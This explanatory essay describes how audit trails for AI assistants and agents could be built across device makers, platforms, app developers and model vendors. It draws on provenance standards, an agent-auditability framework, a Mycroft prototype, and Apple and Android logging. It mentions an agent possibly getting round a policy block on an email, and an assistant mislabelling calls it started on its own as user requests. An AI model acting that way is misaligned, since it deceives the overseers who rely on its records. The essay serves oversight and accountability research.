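# Audit trails for AI assistants: what device makers, platforms, app developers and model vendors would each have to record

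## Who builds an assistant and what an audit trail records

An AI assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language and acts for a user through apps, devices and websites. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of an assistant's actions and what led to them, kept so that others can check it later. Keeping one is hard because several companies usually supply the assistant's parts. One company makes the phone, another runs the assistant, another wrote the booking app, and another may run the AI model that works out what to do. Each company can record only its own part of an action because none of them sees all of it.

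### From voice skills to agents

This division of labour is older than the current generation of AI. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant relied on "skills", small apps from outside developers that could order a taxi or open a garage door. *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?* (Huynh, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes how an assistant handles a spoken pizza order. The assistant has to recognise the speech, infer what the user wants and choose an app. The app may then look up the user's stored preferences, ask another question or call another company's service.

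On the big commercial platforms, all of this passes through the assistant company's servers first. But an Alexa skill runs on its developer's side, where Amazon can't see it. So the assistant company can record what it sent to the skill, but it can't check where the data went next.

Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, further complicated record-keeping. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that an agent with a language model can complete a task without explicit step-by-step instructions. An investigator could in principle read an old-fashioned skill's code and get a fair idea of what it must have done. But an agent makes a new plan for each request, and the same model may well produce a different plan if given the same request again. An investigator therefore cannot be confident of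 recovering a plan that nobody stored.

An early consumer version came in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a ChatGPT with its own computer, which it could use to navigate websites and prompt the user to log in. One suggested request was to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. In September 2026 Meta, Apple and OpenAI all launched assistants that can do more.

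Meta released its assistant, Muse, to adults in the United States on September 8. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card and keeps the real card details hidden. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sending an email or buying anything.

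Apple began rolling out Siri AI, its rebuilt Siri, on September 14 as an English-language beta with iOS 27, the current iPhone operating system. Apple (2026) says the assistant can draw on the user's messages, emails and photos, read what is on the screen, and act inside apps. For example, it can split a bill from a photo and pay friends with Apple Cash. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* notes that it can also use other developers' apps if those developers have added support for it.

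OpenAI unveiled Dots, its personal AI agents, on September 29. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their tasks. At first only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan could use them, but on December 2 OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. A Dot runs in the cloud and has its own virtual Linux computer. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, reports that a new Dot can access only that computer and asks for permission when its tasks need other tools.

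Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Dots can now also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Because the user didn't ask the Dot to do any of this, an audit trail for such an action has to begin with whatever prompted the Dot to act.

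### The four suppliers

Four kinds of company supply the parts of an assistant:

- The device maker supplies the hardware and its operating system, which controls access to sensors, stored data and apps.
- The assistant platform runs the assistant itself. It interprets requests, calls the model and passes work to apps.
- The app developer provides a service that the assistant calls to get something done. "App" is meant broadly, and covers voice skills, plug-ins and tool servers as well as the icons on a phone.
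- The model vendor runs the AI model that the assistant consults.

Many assistants connect to apps and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. A developer puts a small server in front of a service. The server lists the available functions in a standard format, and any assistant that supports MCP can then call them.

One company may fill several of these roles. Meta runs Muse, makes the model behind it, Muse Spark, and owns some of the apps it connects to. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) mentions connectors to Instagram and Facebook alongside those to other companies' services. OpenAI is both platform and model vendor for Dots but, like Meta, does not make the phone.

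Apple comes closest to filling every role. It makes the phone, runs Siri, and writes many of the apps that Siri uses, such as Mail and Messages. It also runs the models, partly on the phone and partly on servers under a system named Private Cloud Compute, as Apple (2026) explains. However, Google (2026) announced jointly with Apple in January that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and MacRumors reports that Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute to machines in Google's cloud.

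A company with three roles may not have a single record of everything. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute does not store users' personal data, so its servers may keep little record of the parts of a request they handle.

### Logs, provenance and audit trails

People use several words for records of this kind more or less interchangeably, which causes confusion.

A log is a file to which software adds a line, usually with the time, whenever something happens. A pizza company's ordering system might add a line for every order and another for every payment.

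The provenance of an action or a piece of data is the history of which people, software and inputs produced it. Huynh and colleagues take their definition from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, and treat the provenance of an assistant's action as its audit trail. They picture it as a graph that links the action to each person, piece of data or program that influenced it. The two ideas overlap a great deal, but provenance is the history itself, while an audit trail is a record of actions and their history that someone has kept, in order, for others to check.

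An audit trail has to show how events are connected, which a collection of logs may not do. Suppose the assistant's log records a call to the pizza app at 18:02, and the pizza company's log records a payment in the same minute. The call may have caused the payment, or the customer may have tapped "order" by hand, and a reader couldn't tell which from these two logs.

Auditability is a property of a whole system. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge its actions afterwards. The evidence has to be trustworthy because a company could keep very detailed logs and still be free to edit them.

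Accountability means that a person or company has to answer for an action, by explaining it and then putting it right or bearing the consequences. Good evidence makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a perfect record of a mistaken pizza order doesn't oblige anyone to refund it, though the pizza company may choose to do so even without a record.

### The restaurant request

Suppose a user tells a phone, "Book a table for four on Friday and tell Sam." Four separate companies supply the phone, the assistant, the model and the booking app. The user knows two people called Sam, and the booking app already has the user's card on file. The assistant books the table, but the app charges a deposit that nobody approved, and the message goes to the wrong Sam.

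| Event | What happens | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device captures the speech | Device maker |
| 2 | The operating system releases the calendar | Device maker |
| 3 | The platform sends context to the model | Assistant platform |
| 4 | The model returns a plan | Model vendor (the platform also sees the output) |
| 5 | The platform calls the booking app | Assistant platform |
| 6 | The app contacts the restaurant | App developer |
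| 7 | The app charges a deposit nobody approved | App developer |
| 8 | The platform looks up "Sam" in its copy of the contacts | Assistant platform |
| 9 | The model picks the wrong Sam | Model vendor (the platform also sees the output) |
| 10 | The device sends the message | Device maker |

Of the ten events, the device maker holds three, the platform three, the model vendor two and the app developer two. The platform can see the most, because the model's two outputs come back to it, but that is still only five.

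Only the app developer has a record of the deposit charge (event 7). The platform has a record of its call to the app (event 5) and of the app's reply, which might only confirm the booking. If the call included a setting that accepts deposits, the app followed its instructions, and the fault lies with the platform, or with the model if the setting came from the model's plan (event 4). Otherwise, the app went beyond its instructions.

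It is also hard to show that the user never agreed. The user could have given approval through the assistant or on the booking app's own screen, so ruling it out requires both companies' records.

Approval features like ChatGPT Wallet do not obviously help here, because they apply to purchases the assistant makes through them. In the restaurant request, the app charges a card it already has, without using the assistant's payment system.

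The misdirected message is harder to trace because several faults would produce the same result. The platform works from a copy of the contacts, which may be out of date and lack the right Sam. The copy may be fine, but the platform may have passed only one of the two Sams to the model. Or the model may have received both and chosen the wrong one. In every case, event 10 is the same, with the device sending a message to the number it received. The model's input at event 9 would show whether it had two Sams to choose from. If it had only one, an investigator would need the platform's lookup at event 8 and the phone's address book to find out why.

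Existing products would divide the ten events differently. If the user made the same request to Siri, and the booking app belonged to another company, Apple could record every event except 6 and 7. Meta could record events 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 with Muse, and OpenAI could record the same events with a Dot.

With cloud assistants, some events may also happen off the phone. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) describes a link to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, that lets ChatGPT read the user's calendar, look up contacts and send email. If "tell Sam" meant an email, events 2 and 10 would presumably take place between OpenAI's servers and Apple's, and the phone's operating system might have no record of either.

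None of these arrangements gives one company all ten. Meta promises Muse's users "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". That may well be true of Muse's own steps, but the trail can't cover what a restaurant's booking service does after Muse has called it, which is where the money went in this example.

### The 2020 call for AI audit trails

The idea that AI systems should keep such records predates all these products. In April 2020, a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their systems. They defined an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing too. They complained that AI systems lacked such logs of their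 design, development and operation, which left nobody accountable for later claims about those systems.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) took as its model the commercial aircraft, whose flight data recorder captures several types of data every second. Standards often specify which audit trails a system must have, and the report cited IEC 61508, a basic safety standard required in nuclear power and many other industries, as an example. AI had no such standard at the time. Developers could already produce code histories, logs of training runs and all of a model's outputs, so the main obstacle was a lack of agreement on which of these to require and how to balance completeness and tamper resistance against efficiency. The report recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and publish them free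 of charge.

An audit trail has a similar purpose to a flight recorder. Crash investigators want evidence that was collected before anyone knew there would be a crash, and people investigating an unexplained charge want the same kind of evidence.

It fits assistants less well in other respects. A dinner reservation is not safety-critical, so the recommendation as written would not cover it, although an assistant that can read email and spend money can clearly do more damage than losing someone a deposit. Aircraft accidents also have recognised investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which Brundage and colleagues mention as the sort of body that audit trails would support. The user with the unwanted deposit has no equivalent investigator and can only contact the customer service departments of the four companies involved.

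The biggest difference is that an aircraft's systems are all on board one machine, so its recorder can take readings from systems that many different manufacturers built. The ten events in the restaurant request happen on a phone and on the servers of at least three other companies, and a recorder in any one of these places would miss at least half of them.

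## What a complete record contains and how one was built for Mycroft

Someone investigating the restaurant request would want to establish what happened, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is reliable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns these questions into a test of whether an AI agent's records are complete. It divides an audit's verdict into five parts, one for each question, and pairs each part with a property that the record must have.

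| Property | Question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the task's phases that the record reveals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them |
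| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Grade of protection against alteration, from none up to digital signatures |

### Scoring the platform's log

Of the four companies in the restaurant request, the assistant platform has the fullest log, with events 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9. If all ten events count as relevant, the platform's action coverage rate is 5/10, or 0.5. Whoever deploys the system decides which events count. Nian and colleagues have in mind events such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents, so one could reasonably leave out the device capturing speech. That would raise the score only to 5/9.

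An action counts as covered if the record contains any field about it, so a log could score 1.0 by noting each time that a tool ran, and nothing else. A companion metric, record fidelity, measures how complete the records of covered actions are. For each covered action, the auditor lists the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and calculates what fraction of them the record contains. Record fidelity is the average of these fractions.

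Suppose each of the platform's five events needs four fields: the time, the caller, the input and the output. The log has all four for every event except the booking call, where it has only the time and the caller. Record fidelity is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9. The score is high even though the missing input would show whether the platform told the app to accept deposits, because the average gives that input the same weight as fields nobody will need.

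Lifecycle coverage means recording phases such as planning, approval and retries. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email, with both actions logged. But the agent had first tried to send a different email, a policy check had blocked it, and a human had approved a rewritten version. If the log omits these earlier steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a successful attempt to get round the block.

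To compute the metric, an auditor divides the run into stretches of consecutive steps in the same phase and calculates the fraction that the record shows. The restaurant request might have six stretches: listening (event 1), gathering context (2 and 3), planning (4), booking (5 and 6), payment (7) and messaging (8 to 10). The platform's log shows four, so its coverage is 4/6, or about 0.67. The "gap burden" is the total number of steps in the missing phases, here two. Both scores depend on how the auditor divides the phases. If payment counts as part of booking, coverage rises to 4/5 and the gap burden falls to one, although the log is unchanged and still has no trace of the deposit.

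It is also hard to tell from a log whether a phase never took place. If the log contains no approval, nobody may have approved anything, or the software may not record approvals. Such a log can't settle the matter when a user says "I never agreed to a deposit." Nian and colleagues call this an open measurement problem and suggest that software may have to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends.

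To establish responsibility, the auditor tries to trace each action back from whatever carried it out to whoever started it. The deposit's chain might run from the booking app through the assistant platform and the model to the user. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the whole chain can be traced from the record. The platform can't score above 0.5, because it has no record of the other five events. The app developer has the booking app's end of the deposit's chain, but if it logs only that a request came from the assistant, it can't show whether the user asked for the charge or the model initiated it.

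### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

Policy checkability applies to rules that a machine can check. Given a record, such a rule has three possible results: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the record can't settle the matter. Suppose the platform has these rules:

- A charge needs prior approval.
- The assistant calls the booking app at most once per request.
- If a name matches more than one contact, the assistant asks the user which one.

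The platform's log is enough to check the rule about booking calls, since the platform makes all of them. It is enough to check the rule about contacts if it includes the lookup results and any questions the user was asked. It isn't enough to check the rule about charges, which the user is complaining about, because the charge isn't in it. The platform therefore scores 2/3.

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let S be the set of steps whose records could help to supply them. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, the rule is undecidable. The proof is that deciding the rule requires the fields recorded across S to include all of F.

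This follows almost directly from the definitions, and Nian and colleagues say it is "not a deep result", but it is a problem for companies that log a great deal. A booking app with no approval field can't show that its customers approved their charges, however many charges it logs. It also can't show that it followed any other rule that mentions approval. An investigator can't recover the missing information later, because it left no trace anywhere.

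The proposition is arguably slightly too strong for compound rules. If a charge must be approved and be under $50, a record of an $80 charge proves a violation even without an approval field. Splitting the rule in two solves this, but doesn't help with the deposit, where the only question is whether it was approved.

Adding the app developer's log to the platform's would show the charge, its time and its amount. It might still be impossible to tell whether the rule was followed, because neither log has to mention approval. The obvious remedy is to require every charge to have an approval field that is always filled in, even if the value is "none".

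Sending a message to the wrong Sam is harder to cover with a rule. The framework leaves out rules like "Send the message to the person the user meant" because they depend on what the user had in mind. The rule about asking the user when more than one contact matches is a rough substitute. If the platform's copy of the contacts held only one Sam, the assistant followed the rule and still messaged the wrong person.

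Nian and colleagues argue that companies' existing monitoring tools may fall short, because a dashboard can show prompts and tool names but omit approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against editing. Records would still matter with better models, since many failures come from the surrounding system, for example when an outside service changes or a developer updates a skill. The deposit could well be one of these failures, as the booking app could have charged the card even if the model's plan was flawless.

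Under the formal definition, a run is auditable only if it meets a threshold on each of seven metrics, so excellent coverage can't make up for a record that anyone could have edited. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds, so a score of 0.5 or 0.67 has no agreed meaning yet. They also haven't done a complete audit of a deployed system. Their experiments test separate parts of the idea with tools they developed themselves. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist of what a record might lack than as a scoring system.

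### Describing what happened in PROV

The checklist doesn't dictate a format. In April 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published one called PROV, which can describe the history of more or less anything. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types:

- An entity is a thing whose history someone wants to describe. It can be digital, physical or abstract, but some of its features must be fixed.
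- An activity is a process that takes time and uses, changes or produces entities, such as sending a message.
- An agent is something that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Labelled links join these into a graph. In the restaurant request, the message to Sam is an entity, and a "wasGeneratedBy" link joins it to the activity of sending. A "used" link joins the sending to a phone number, and an "actedOnBehalfOf" link joins the assistant to the user. Under PROV's definition of delegation, whoever the agent acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so the user keeps some even if the assistant messages the wrong person. The links point from later things to earlier ones, so an investigator can start with the message and work back.

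PROV also has a type for plans, which are sets of steps an agent intends to take. The model's plan at event 4 would fit this type well. With the plan in the graph, an investigator could see whether the plan included a deposit and compare it with what the companies did.

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) works through an example involving several organisations. A newspaper publishes a chart of crime statistics, and a blogger named Betty thinks she has found an error in it. She learns from the provenance that Derek made the chart on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc, using a government dataset. The newspaper, the chart company and the government each put their own prefix on the identifiers they create, so the chart company's record can point to the government's dataset unambiguously. Betty can follow the links across all three organisations only because each has supplied its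 part of the record.

The "wasDerivedFrom" link, which means that one entity influenced the making of another, needs the most judgement. Moreau and Missier point out that using something isn't enough. If a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, people wouldn't normally say that the painting derives from that paint. PROV doesn't specify how to decide. With an old-fashioned skill, a programmer can often decide by reading the code. But a language model may receive the calendar, the contacts and the user's words in a single prompt, and it is much harder to work out which of them shaped the answer. A record can safely state that the model received the calendar, but it would be an interpretation to state that the calendar influenced the choice of Sam.

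### Templates and bindings

Producing PROV directly is laborious because programmers have to write code that creates every node and link. In *A Templating System to Generate Provenance*, Moreau, Batlajery and colleagues have a designer draw the graph once as a template, with placeholders called variables for the details. The running program only has to log values for the variables, known as bindings. Other software can later insert the bindings into the template to produce the full graph.

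For event 5, the template might have an activity in which the platform sends [request] to [app] at [time]. The bindings would be a request number, the name of the booking app and 18:02. During a long task, the program can log some bindings as it goes and the rest later, which would suit assistants that work in the background for hours.

Moreau and colleagues tested this on 6,893 sets of bindings from four applications, including a car-pooling service and a system that tracks food deliveries to schools. The bindings took up about 40% as much space as the full graphs. Filling in a template on a laptop took an average of 0.23 milliseconds, excluding file reads and writes.

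A template also determines what the record can contain. If it has no variable for approval, the program has nowhere to record one, and the proposition about missing fields applies. Even with the variable, an approval can be missing from the record, because the software has a mode that drops optional variables when they are empty. Moreau and colleagues would use that mode in a deployed application. For debugging, they find it useful to have a strict mode that stops with an error if a variable has no value. A designer who cares about approvals would therefore have to make that variable mandatory.

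### The Mycroft prototype

Huynh and colleagues used this method to build an audit trail for Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant. (Huynh and Moreau had also worked on the templating system.) They designed four templates:

- "intent_matching" records what Mycroft took the user's spoken request to mean.
- "skill_invocation" records the skill that Mycroft then ran, the request that the skill sent to an outside web service, the user data in that request, and the service's response.
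- "sa_response" records what the skill did, if anything, and what Mycroft said back to the user.
- "user_datapoint" describes an item of the user's data, with its type and value.

Next, they added code to the part of Mycroft that interprets requests and to each skill they wanted to track. This code sends a message with the relevant values whenever one of these events occurs.

A new skill, "prov-auditor-skill", collects the messages. It loads when Mycroft starts and listens for the special message types on the message bus, an internal channel between Mycroft's core software and its skills. Mycroft AI's *MessageBus* explains how a skill can register a function that runs whenever a particular type of message appears there. The prov-auditor-skill converts the messages' contents into bindings and saves them to disk. It takes the user's data items directly from Mycroft's configuration.

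The user can then ask, "Which services got my personal data". The auditor skill builds the graph from the saved bindings and searches it for user data that a skill used to get a response from an outside service. If a weather skill had sent the user's location to a forecasting service and received a forecast, the search would find the location and the name of the service. A text generator then puts the result into a sentence template that the researchers wrote by hand. In their demonstration, the answer begins "Your geo-location". Apparently, a skill that sent data but logged no reply would be missed, because the search looks only for data that led to a response.

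The prototype does well on action recoverability, at least for the skills with added code, but less well on the other four properties. Huynh and colleagues don't mention a variable for approvals or failed attempts. They point out that voice assistants often accept commands from anyone within earshot, so the chain of responsibility may end at an unknown voice. They also don't describe anything that would stop someone with access to the disk from editing the saved bindings. These gaps are forgivable because the prototype was built to show where personal data goes, but settling a dispute over a charge would require a fuller record.

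### Learning what is normal

The auditor skill only responds to questions. Huynh and colleagues suggest that software could also search the trail for regular patterns, which they call norms, and warn the user about departures from them.

One example is a garage door with a voice app. Over time, the trail might show that on weekdays the door opens for two to five minutes at around 08:00 and 18:00, when the owner goes to work and comes home. Occasionally it opens at 05:00 or 06:00 because the owner has to travel. At weekends it may stay open for longer, between 09:00 and 22:00, for example while the owner washes the car. The assistant could alert the owner if someone asked it to open the door at night, or if the door opened at the usual time but stayed open much longer than normal.

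They didn't build this part, so there is no evidence on how often it would raise false alarms. The software would presumably send a warning the first time the owner leaves at 05:00, because it would have no similar case for comparison. Garage door use is also unusually regular. People give a general assistant many one-off errands, which leave fewer patterns to find.

In the restaurant request, a warning might have caught the message if the user always makes plans with one Sam and hardly ever writes to the other. A warning is less likely to have caught the deposit. The platform couldn't flag the charge as unusual because the charge isn't in its trail. The app developer could look for unusual charges, but if it takes deposits from most of its customers, this one would look normal even if the user never agreed to it.

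### Is the lack of audit trails a business decision?

Huynh and colleagues built the prototype with existing technology and open standards. They used it to argue that the absence of audit trails from commercial assistants like Alexa is "fundamentally a business decision" and not a technical limitation.

Mycroft was easy to try it on because the code was open, so the researchers could alter both the assistant and its skills. Mycroft also didn't isolate its skills as Alexa and Google Assistant do, so a single skill could collect data about all the others. This lack of isolation is also a security risk. *Bus Service*, from the manual of OpenVoiceOS, a community successor to Mycroft, states that everything connected to the message bus receives every message. It also warns that skills share one connection by default, which lets a malicious skill interfere with the rest. An auditor skill and a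 spying skill would need much the same access, so Amazon and Google have a decent security reason not to allow either.

A commercial platform already runs the assistant, so it could log each time an app asks for the user's data. Huynh and colleagues propose this as the first step, and their argument is convincing here because the platform wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation.

The paper's argument is weaker for what happens after the data reaches an app. The paper suggests that platforms could analyse app code when developers submit it, but accepts that a platform can't enforce logging in code that runs elsewhere, as Alexa skills do. It argues that this architecture was a choice, since some Google Assistant apps work differently. That is reasonable for a small voice skill, but less plausible for a restaurant booking company, which would have a payment system with or without the assistant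 and is unlikely to hand it over to a platform. Whether to log those charges in a usable form is still a business decision, but one for the booking company rather than the platform.

Huynh and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, where they call complete and useful trails "a considerable technical and business challenge" and say that platforms will at least have to give developers the tools and incentives to report what they do with data.

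Huynh and colleagues also report no user study or performance figures, so it is unclear whether people would ask such questions, whether they would understand the answers, or how much the logging would slow an assistant down. Measurements of the templating system are encouraging, but they come from other applications and cover only filling in templates. Mycroft was unlikely to supply the missing evidence, because the company was close to collapse by early 2023. In *Mycroft Winding Down Operations*, its chief executive, Lewis, told investors to be ready to write their investment down to zero and expected the company to have no employees by March without new funding.

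### Adding prompts and model responses

The Mycroft templates suit an assistant that matches each request to a skill. They have no variables for a language model's prompts or responses, which newer assistants depend on. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include prompts and responses.

In this scheme, an AI agent is a type of PROV agent, and each tool run or model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt, generates a response and links to a description of the model, including its provider, name and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The prompt, the response and the agent's resulting decision are all entities, so they are in the same graph as ordinary data, and an investigator can follow the links between them.

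Souza and colleagues implemented the scheme for tools that use MCP, the open standard for connecting assistants to apps. A developer adds a one-line marker to a tool's code, and the software records the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. The developer also has to call the model through a wrapper that saves the prompt and response. If the tool relied on the model's response, the software links the record of the tool's run to the record of the model call.

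They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of the object, sensors collect data, a physics model explores possible settings for upcoming layers, and another program scores the options. An agent then prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose one. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so a single mistake may affect many later ones.

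The graph lets people trace a mistake in both directions. If the agent made a strange choice at layer 2, a researcher can retrieve the prompt and response behind it and work back through the scores to the original sensor data. The researcher can also work forward to find later choices that relied on the strange one.

This would help in investigating the message sent to the wrong Sam. An investigator could follow the links back from the message to the model's answer at event 9 and the exact contacts in its prompt. They could also follow the links forward from that answer and might find other errors, such as a reminder that the assistant later sent to the same person.

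Souza and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they demonstrated five kinds of query on a workflow that imitated the real one. Their implementation records only the agent's identifier and name, although the scheme allows other details, such as the versions of the model and the tools. If a company updated its agent between an incident and the investigation, the record would show which agent had acted but not which version.

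The laboratory also had the advantage of running both the agent and its tools. In the sample code, the tool calls the model, so the same software can record both and link them. In the restaurant request, however, the platform calls the model and the booking company runs the tool. With PROV-AGENT, the platform could keep much better records of events 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, including every prompt and response, but the deposit would still be recorded only in the booking company's log, if at all.

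## What the device and its operating system can record

On a phone, the operating system comes closest to the position that Oak Ridge had with its printer. An app has to request access from the operating system before it can use the microphone, the user's location, the contacts or the calendar. An assistant often has to go through the operating system to use another installed app, too. However, the operating system doesn't run the booking company's servers.

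On Android, for example, apps can offer "app functions", such as creating a note, for assistants to call. Google's developer documentation page *AppFunctionManager* labels the feature experimental and says an assistant needs a special permission to use it. A developer who blogs as utzcoz (2026) follows a request for cat photos through the system. The assistant picks a function in the gallery app and passes the call to Android's system server, which checks the caller and its permissions, then forwards the call. The reply comes back the same way.

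Android could log both the assistant's call to the gallery app and the app's reply, even if neither the assistant nor the app logged anything. This log would be useful in a dispute between a platform and an app developer, because the maker of the operating system is often neither of them. Google is less independent when its own assistant, Gemini, makes the call.

### Fields for events 1, 2 and 10

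An investigator would want roughly these fields for each of the device maker's three events in the restaurant request:

| Event | Fields |
|---|---|
| 1. The device captures the speech | Time; what started the listening (wake phrase, button or touch); whether the device was locked; who spoke, and how confident the software was; the transcript and ideally the audio |
| 2. The operating system releases the calendar | Time; which program asked; which entries it received; the permission that allowed it, and when the user granted it |
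| 10. The device sends the message | Time; which program asked; the number and the contact entry it came from; the text; whether the user confirmed it |

All three also need the same request number, or nobody can be sure that they belong together.

The lock state and the speaker's identity are separate fields because an unlocked phone may well act on a guest's command. Software can compare a voice with the owner's, but the result is an estimate, so the record should include a confidence score as well as a name. The audio matters because a transcript is an interpretation of it. If the user said "Pam" and the phone transcribed it as "Sam", every later record would repeat the wrong name.

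### What Apple records

Developers make their apps' actions available to Siri through a framework called App Intents. Apple's engineers explained how this works in iOS 27 at a question session (Apple, 2026). To work with the new Siri, an action has to fit one of Apple's predefined types (schemas). A language model interprets the user's words and picks an action, and a "system orchestrator" can combine actions from many apps. One developer at the session pointed out that an app cannot directly invoke another app's intents. The orchestrator is therefore a natural place to log what Siri does across apps.

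According to Apple, the orchestrator relies on a search index of the user's content and an "App Toolbox", both working entirely on the device. MacRumors explains that the toolbox identifies which app tools might help with a request. A log made at that step could include the tools it identified as well as the one Siri used.

Siri may also do less than it does in the restaurant example. Apple's engineers suggested that shopping and food-ordering apps could use a general search schema. With that schema, Siri opens the app at its search results and the user completes the order by hand. If the booking app worked like this, the deposit would depend on what the user saw and tapped in the app, and an orchestrator log could show that Siri had stopped before the payment.

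Apple gives users two reports on what their devices do, but neither lists the orchestrator's calls. The older one, the App Privacy Report, has to be turned on by the user. Apple's *About App Privacy Report* explains that the data is stored encrypted on the device and that turning the report off erases it. According to Apple's *Inspecting app activity data*, when an app uses a protected resource, the phone records the app, the resource, and the start and end times. The phone keeps seven days of these entries.

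The documented resources are the camera, contacts, location, media library, microphone, photos and screen recording. The calendar is not among them, so event 2 would apparently leave no entry. An app that read the contacts would leave an entry, but the entry would not include which names it read or why.

For network connections, the report lists each domain that an app contacted, the times of the first and latest connections, and a count for the past seven days. If the booking app contacted its server 40 times that week, the report would give the times of only two of those connections. Another field marks whether the app or the user initiated the connection, but it is of limited use for investigating the deposit because iOS by default attributes an app's ordinary connections to the app, even when the app loads data in direct response to a tap.

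The newer report is the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report. PCC is Private Cloud Compute, the server system that runs Apple's larger models. Apple says the report shows requests the device sent to PCC, including those from an Apple Watch, and requests to Extensions, which connect Apple Intelligence to other AI services. It doesn't cover work the device does itself. The user has to turn it on and select a duration, and can then export a file. The original choices were 15 minutes, seven days or off, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1*.

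Apple warns that the report may miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. An iPhone disables Face ID after several failed attempts, so the missing requests may have been made while someone else had the phone.

heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* cites a 9to5Mac survey in which only 15% of respondents found anything in their Apple Intelligence reports. The survey apparently predates the new Siri, which may send more data to the servers.

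For the user with the unwanted deposit, the most helpful Apple record might be the conversation history in the Siri app, which syncs across devices through iCloud. It should include the original request and Siri's reply, unless the automatic deletion that MacRumors (2026) reported before the app's release has removed them.

### When the device has the only copy

Apple says PCC uses a request's data only to answer it, sends the result back to the device, and keeps neither the data nor the result. Apple may collect the approximate size of the request and response, the features involved and the time taken, but it doesn't link these to an account. Apple describes similar protections for the part of PCC that runs in Google's cloud, where, according to 9to5Mac, the system regularly recycles the software that runs the models.

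Suppose the restaurant request goes to Siri and PCC runs the model. The prompt for event 9 is the key evidence about the wrong Sam. The phone sends it to PCC, which discards it after replying. After that, only the phone can have a copy, so if it didn't keep one, Apple couldn't recover the prompt for a customer.

The user must also have turned the report on before the incident, and with the seven-day setting has about a week to export the evidence. Someone who first notices the deposit on a monthly card statement would probably be too late.

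Under the previous arrangement for Siri, Apple might have had a transcript of a disputed request and no practical way to find it. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, describes storing transcripts for up to two years under a random identifier. The device changed the identifier several times an hour, and Apple didn't tie it to an account.

I'd not call either arrangement a mistake.

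Apple can't leak data it doesn't have, and most requests never lead to a dispute. But PCC's design allows the phone to keep a fuller record for longer, on by default and under the user's control. Other companies might distrust such a record, because a user can edit an exported text file and Apple has no copy to compare it with. Having the phone's hardware sign the record could help reveal edits.

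### Android and Windows

Google has gone further towards logging what assistants do in apps. Liao's *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main* added code to Android that creates a table with one row for each app-function call. Each row records the assistant, the app it called, the time and the duration. It can also record what triggered the call, a link to the user's original request, and an identifier that groups related calls.

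For event 5, the row might show that the assistant called the booking app at 18:02, that the call took 1.4 seconds, and that a user's query triggered it. The table has no column for the function, its inputs or the reply, so the row would look the same whether the assistant made a booking, cancelled one or agreed to a deposit.

The assistant also supplies the trigger and the link, which Android copies into the table. If an assistant acted on its own initiative but labelled the call a user query, the table would contain the same wrong label.

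Google's *AppInteractionAttribution*, the published reference for Android 17, retains the link and three types of trigger: a user query, a task the user scheduled, and "other". It doesn't include the identifier for grouping calls, and without that identifier it would be harder to tell that two calls belonged to one request. Google's *AppInteractionContract* describes a history that apps with the right permission can read.

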